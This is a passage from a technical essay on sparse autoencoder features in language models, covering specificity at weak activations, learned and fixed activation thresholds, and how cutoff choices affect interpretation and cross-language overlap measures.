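| Interference alone | 150 | 20 | 150 | 20 |
| Tolerance due to softmax alone | 150 | 150 | 20 | 20 |
| Interference that softmax lets training tolerate | 150 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If removing softmax left the number of false activations unchanged, that would count against the softmax explanation. If the wider students had less overlap but just as many false activations, that would count against interference. If all four students had similar numbers of false activations, the autoencoder would become the most likely cause, since it is the only part the experiment doesn't vary.

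The squared penalty could spoil the comparison because it makes a student match the teacher's logits even for words that have almost no chance of coming next, which it could ignore with softmax. To match them, the student might have to store more concepts, and its directions might then overlap more. The extra interference could cancel the benefit of removing softmax, in which case an unchanged number of false activations would not be evidence against the softmax explanation.

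## What is lost and gained when weak activations are ignored

For many purposes, researchers can ignore a feature's weak activations. They can leave them out of the feature's description, or set them to zero inside the model and check whether its predictions get worse. Templeton and colleagues weren't very worried about low specificity at weak activations, because they expected the weakest ones to mean little and the largest to influence the model's behaviour most. Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if they contribute little in total and nothing that the strong ones lack, but neither condition is guaranteed.

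### Weighting tokens by activation

To judge how much false weak activations matter, Bricken and colleagues weighted the Arabic feature's tokens by activation in an expected value plot, a method from earlier work by Cammarata and others. This weighting is appropriate if a feature's effects on the logits are proportional to its activation.

The weighting can make a feature look much more specific. In the lighthouse example, 700 of the 1,000 active tokens were about lighthouses, including 97 of the 100 with activations above 4. The table shows one way the other 300 could be spread across the bands, treating each activation as the midpoint of its original band.

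| Activation | Active tokens | Mismatches | Total activation | Activation on mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 520 | 250 | 260 | 125 |
| 1–2 | 210 | 38 | 315 | 57 |
| 2–3 | 110 | 7 | 275 | 17.5 |
| 3–4 | 60 | 2 | 210 | 7 |
| 4–10 | 100 | 3 | 587 | 13.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 1,647 | 220 |

Mismatches make up 30% of the active tokens but only 13% of the total activation, so specificity is 70% by count and 87% when weighted by activation. The gap can be much larger. Suppose another feature has an activation of 0.5 on 900 tokens, 90 of which fit its concept, and an activation of 9 on 100 tokens, all of which fit. Its specificity is 19% by count and 70% when weighted.

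Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens that activate the Arabic feature. Its share should be higher when tokens are weighted by activation strength, because the feature is more specific to Arabic at higher activations. Bricken and colleagues say only that this weighted share is most of the total.

Weighted specificity is a poor guide to any single token. A researcher who sees the lighthouse feature activate at 0.5 and concludes that the text is about lighthouses will be wrong almost half the time, however high the feature's weighted specificity is.

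The strongest activations do not necessarily supply most of a feature's total activation. The 62 tokens above half the lighthouse feature's maximum account for only 25% of its total, while the 730 tokens with activations below 2 account for 35%. Strong activations make up a larger share when activations are squared, which is how they affect the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The 62 strongest tokens supply about half of the squared total, and the 730 weakest supply about a tenth.

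### Setting weak activations to zero

This difference helps explain why a threshold can remove many activations while adding little reconstruction error. If the rest of the reconstruction is right, setting the lighthouse feature's activations below 1 to zero removes over half of them, but adds only about 2% of the squared error that removing the whole feature would add. Templeton and colleagues similarly observed in Claude 3 Sonnet that setting activations below a threshold to zero could improve specificity at the weak end without substantially increasing the reconstruction error. They gave no figures and didn't report the effect on the model's predictions.

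A forum post, *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, compared four ways of removing weak activations in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They removed the weakest few at each token, those below a percentage of the feature's maximum, the lowest percentile of each feature's activations, or those below one fixed value for all features. The fixed value worked best. It could halve the number of active features per token while raising the model's loss by about 0.08. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 8%.

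The fixed cutoff probably did best because an activation of 3 contributes the same amount to the reconstruction whichever feature it belongs to. A cutoff at 10% of each feature's maximum would remove that activation from a feature that reaches 40 but keep an activation of 0.2 on a feature that reaches 1. A relative cutoff may still be more useful for someone reading a single feature's examples.

The post also tested whether weak activations are noise by comparing how removing them affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions. If the autoencoder were merely copying noise that doesn't affect the predictions, removing weak activations would make only the reconstruction worse. Both became worse, so at least some of the removed activations affected the predictions. But the test halved the number of active features, which is a severe cut, so the faintest activations could still be noise.

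It is also hard to tell whether an increase of 0.08 is small. Gao and colleagues replaced part of GPT-4's activity with the reconstruction from their largest autoencoder. The result scored 98.2% on a common scale where setting that activity to zero scores 0% and leaving it unchanged scores 100%. Yet the model's loss was about what they would expect from a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. This measures the autoencoder's whole error rather than the effect of a threshold, but it shows that an increase in loss that looks negligible on one scale can be large on another.

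How much reconstruction accuracy is lost when weak activations are dropped also depends on the autoencoder's design. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one whose features carry over some of their activation from earlier tokens. Most of its nonzero values are small remainders of those earlier activations. When it and standard autoencoders are limited to the same number of their largest activations, it reconstructs as well as they do. Another design in the comparison uses many features at once to predict part of the activity from context, but loses much of its accuracy under the same limit.

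### Thresholds learned during training

Researchers can train the autoencoder with a threshold instead of removing weak activations afterwards. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues used one calculation to determine whether a feature is active and another to estimate how strongly. They applied the sparsity penalty only to the first, so it no longer shrank the activations. These gated autoencoders needed about half as many active features as ordinary ones for a comparable reconstruction.

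If the two calculations use the same direction, a gate is equivalent to a JumpReLU function:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z)=\begin{cases}z & \text{if } z>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is the feature's reading after the bias and $\theta$ is its threshold. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trained autoencoders with a separate threshold for each feature and a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for every active feature, however strong its activation. Raising a feature's threshold removes the penalty $\lambda$ on each input where the feature is no longer active, but may increase the reconstruction error. Training stops raising the threshold when these two effects balance.

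In a simple case, this balance depends directly on specificity. Suppose that a share $s$ of the readings right at the threshold are correct, the others are false, and the rest of the reconstruction is perfect. Dropping a correct reading adds $\theta^2$ to the squared error, while dropping a false one removes $\theta^2$. The threshold therefore settles where

$$(2s-1)\,\theta^2=\lambda$$

With $\lambda=1$, the threshold is 1 if all the readings at that level are correct, 1.4 if three-quarters are, and 2.2 if 60% are. It never ends up at a level where half or fewer are correct, because dropping those readings doesn't increase the error on average.

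JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed Gemma 2 9B's activity at least as well as gated and TopK ones with the same number of active features. People and automated tests found the features of all three types about equally interpretable. The result was similar when raters who didn't know which type they were seeing judged 342 features from gated and ordinary autoencoders on a scale from 0 to 2. Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26). But the raters looked mainly for an explanation of each feature's strongest examples, so any improvement in the weak activations would have had little effect on their ratings.

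Gao and colleagues offer more relevant evidence from TopK autoencoders, which also remove many small activations. They described features of GPT-2 small with short token patterns and tested the descriptions on random activations instead of the strongest ones. At a similar sparsity, the share of activations that the descriptions covered was over 1.5 times as large for TopK features as for ReLU features. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK features have fewer spurious activations. Even so, they found that a large fraction of random activations didn't fit a single concept well, especially in GPT-4.

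Removing an autoencoder's weak activations after training leaves its feature directions unchanged, whereas strictly limiting the number of active features during training can mix correlated concepts into those directions. In the toy experiments of *Sparse but Wrong*, the mixed directions gave a better reconstruction than the correct ones would have. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU autoencoder with a light sparsity penalty and then removing its weakest activations was sometimes more efficient than training with a heavier penalty.

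### Whether features should count as off below half their maximum

In a forum discussion of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, one participant proposed a much stricter cutoff than these thresholds, treating each feature as off for interpretation when its activation is below about half its maximum. A reader would then see only the concepts the model was strongly representing, without the noisy ones. The participant also wondered how many tokens would still have any strongly active features.

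How much text goes unexplained when weak activations are ignored depends heavily on the shape of the activation distributions. Suppose a token has 100 active features, each with the same distribution as the lighthouse feature, so that 6.2% of its nonzero activations are above half the maximum. If the features are independent, the token has about six strong features on average and almost always has at least one. If the figure is 1% instead, about 37% of tokens have none, so ignoring activations below half the maximum could leave a large part of the text without any explanation.

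Another participant agreed that strong activations matter more, and suggested measuring specificity as a share of total activation, which is the idea behind the expected value plot. But they objected to ignoring weak activations because later parts of the model may combine them. For example, a later feature might add the activations of a Golden Gate Bridge feature and a positive sentiment feature, then subtract 1.5. If both are at 1, the later feature activates at 0.5, but a researcher using the half-maximum rule would overlook both causes if each has a maximum of 10. The participant also suggested that a concept such as deception might be spread across weak activations of several features, none of which would reveal it alone.

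The participant acknowledged one piece of evidence against this worry, from Templeton's group. When the group suppressed a feature for errors in code, Claude 3 Sonnet predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without its bug. If the model had represented the error mostly through weak activations of other features, suppressing one feature might not have had that effect. However, the group set the feature to minus five times its maximum, a much larger change than turning it off. The result shows that the feature can control the prediction, but it provides little evidence about what weak activations normally do.

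A small informal experiment, reported in another forum comment, suggests that weaker features help a model distinguish similar names. An attention head, a part of a language model that selects which earlier tokens to take information from, attended to "Mary" rather than "John". It still did so when the experimenter rebuilt the activity from only the three strongest features. When "Martha" replaced "John", the head needed more features to pick out "Mary".

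To see why this could happen, suppose the three strongest features put "Mary" 4 points above "John", and all the others together can change the gap by at most 1. "Mary" wins without them. If the three strongest features put "Mary" only 0.5 above "Martha", the others can reverse the order. This fits the commenter's guess that weak activations matter when a task depends on a fine distinction, though the experiment covered only one example with one head. It also doesn't test the half-maximum rule directly, because the fourth-strongest feature at a token could be close to its own maximum.

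Activation strength may be the wrong basis for choosing which features to keep. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) compared features' activations with their gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly. Many highly active features had little influence by this measure, while a few weakly active ones may have had some. Because gradients describe only small changes, they can miss the effect of removing a feature entirely, but the result is still a reason not to assume that weak activations are unimportant.

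### Weak activations and the overlap between languages

Keeping every nonzero activation has costs too, especially when a measure treats them all equally. One such measure is intersection over union, which researchers at Anthropic used to compare the features active on English texts with those active on their French translations:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{number of features active in both texts}}{\text{number active in at least one}}$$

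Suppose two texts each strongly activate 40 features, 30 of them shared, and weakly activate another 160, 10 of them shared. The strong features alone give an overlap of 30/50, or 60%. Including the weak ones lowers it to 40/360, or about 11%.

Weak activations can also raise the overlap between two texts as the texts get longer. Suppose spurious activations are independent in the two texts, and each feature has a 10% chance of activating spuriously at least once in a short text. Spurious activations alone then give an overlap of about 5%. In texts long enough to raise that chance to 50%, the overlap is 33%, even if the texts share no meaning.

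In September 2025, the Anthropic researchers reported that the overlap between translations rose with length, and considered two explanations. One was that small spurious activations, or features unrelated to meaning, such as those for position in the text, might dominate the measure. The other was that the model might build up a richer representation of the meaning as it reads, making the two languages look more alike.

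To separate these, they compared the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, then the last sentences. Sentences don't get longer on average through a paragraph, so if only length mattered, both pairs should overlap equally. The last sentences tended to overlap more. When the texts were unrelated, last sentences overlapped less than first ones. Both results support the richer representation, and the second makes it unlikely that position alone explains the greater overlap between matching last sentences.

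The researchers present this as preliminary. It is evidence about why overlap rises through a text, but weak activations could still distort the overall level of overlap, as in the 60% and 11% example. Recalculating the overlap at several thresholds would show the size of any distortion.

### Cutoffs in practice

Researchers who use features for other purposes often have to choose a cutoff without knowing where activations stop being meaningful. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) looked for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. They trained an autoencoder with 3,000 features on about 80 million words, representing each word by numbers that described it in context and the probabilities the two models gave it. For each feature, they took the 50 words with the highest activations, kept those whose activations were in the top 75% or above 25% of the highest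 one, and had a language model label the group.

They call this second cutoff "somewhat arbitrary", but say they needed some rule to select representative words. The limit of 50 words is much stricter. On average, 50 features were active per word, so if all the features were in use, each was active on an average of about 1.3 million words. The top 50 were then roughly one in 27,000. They measured the difference between the two models only on the selected words. For a feature labelled as "were" in phrases like "if you were", the measured difference can therefore show that one model does better on the clearest examples, but not that it does better on every word that activates the feature.

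Some studies analyze only the stronger activations but keep the weaker ones in the model. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) selects the most active features on each prompt and removes different combinations of them while holding the rest of the activity fixed. This avoids the damage that deleting every weak activation could do. However, the results describe what the strong features do with the weak ones still present, and may not hold for the strong features alone.

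Studies also use such different cutoffs that their specificity figures are hard to compare. The study of features across layers used 20% of each feature's maximum, and the Boltz-1 study normally used 60%. In the lighthouse example, a 20% cutoff keeps 270 of the 1,000 active tokens, raising specificity from 70% to 96% but lowering sensitivity from 50% to 18%. If none of the three mismatches with activations above 4 exceeds 6, a 60% cutoff raises specificity to 100% but lowers sensitivity to less than 3%.
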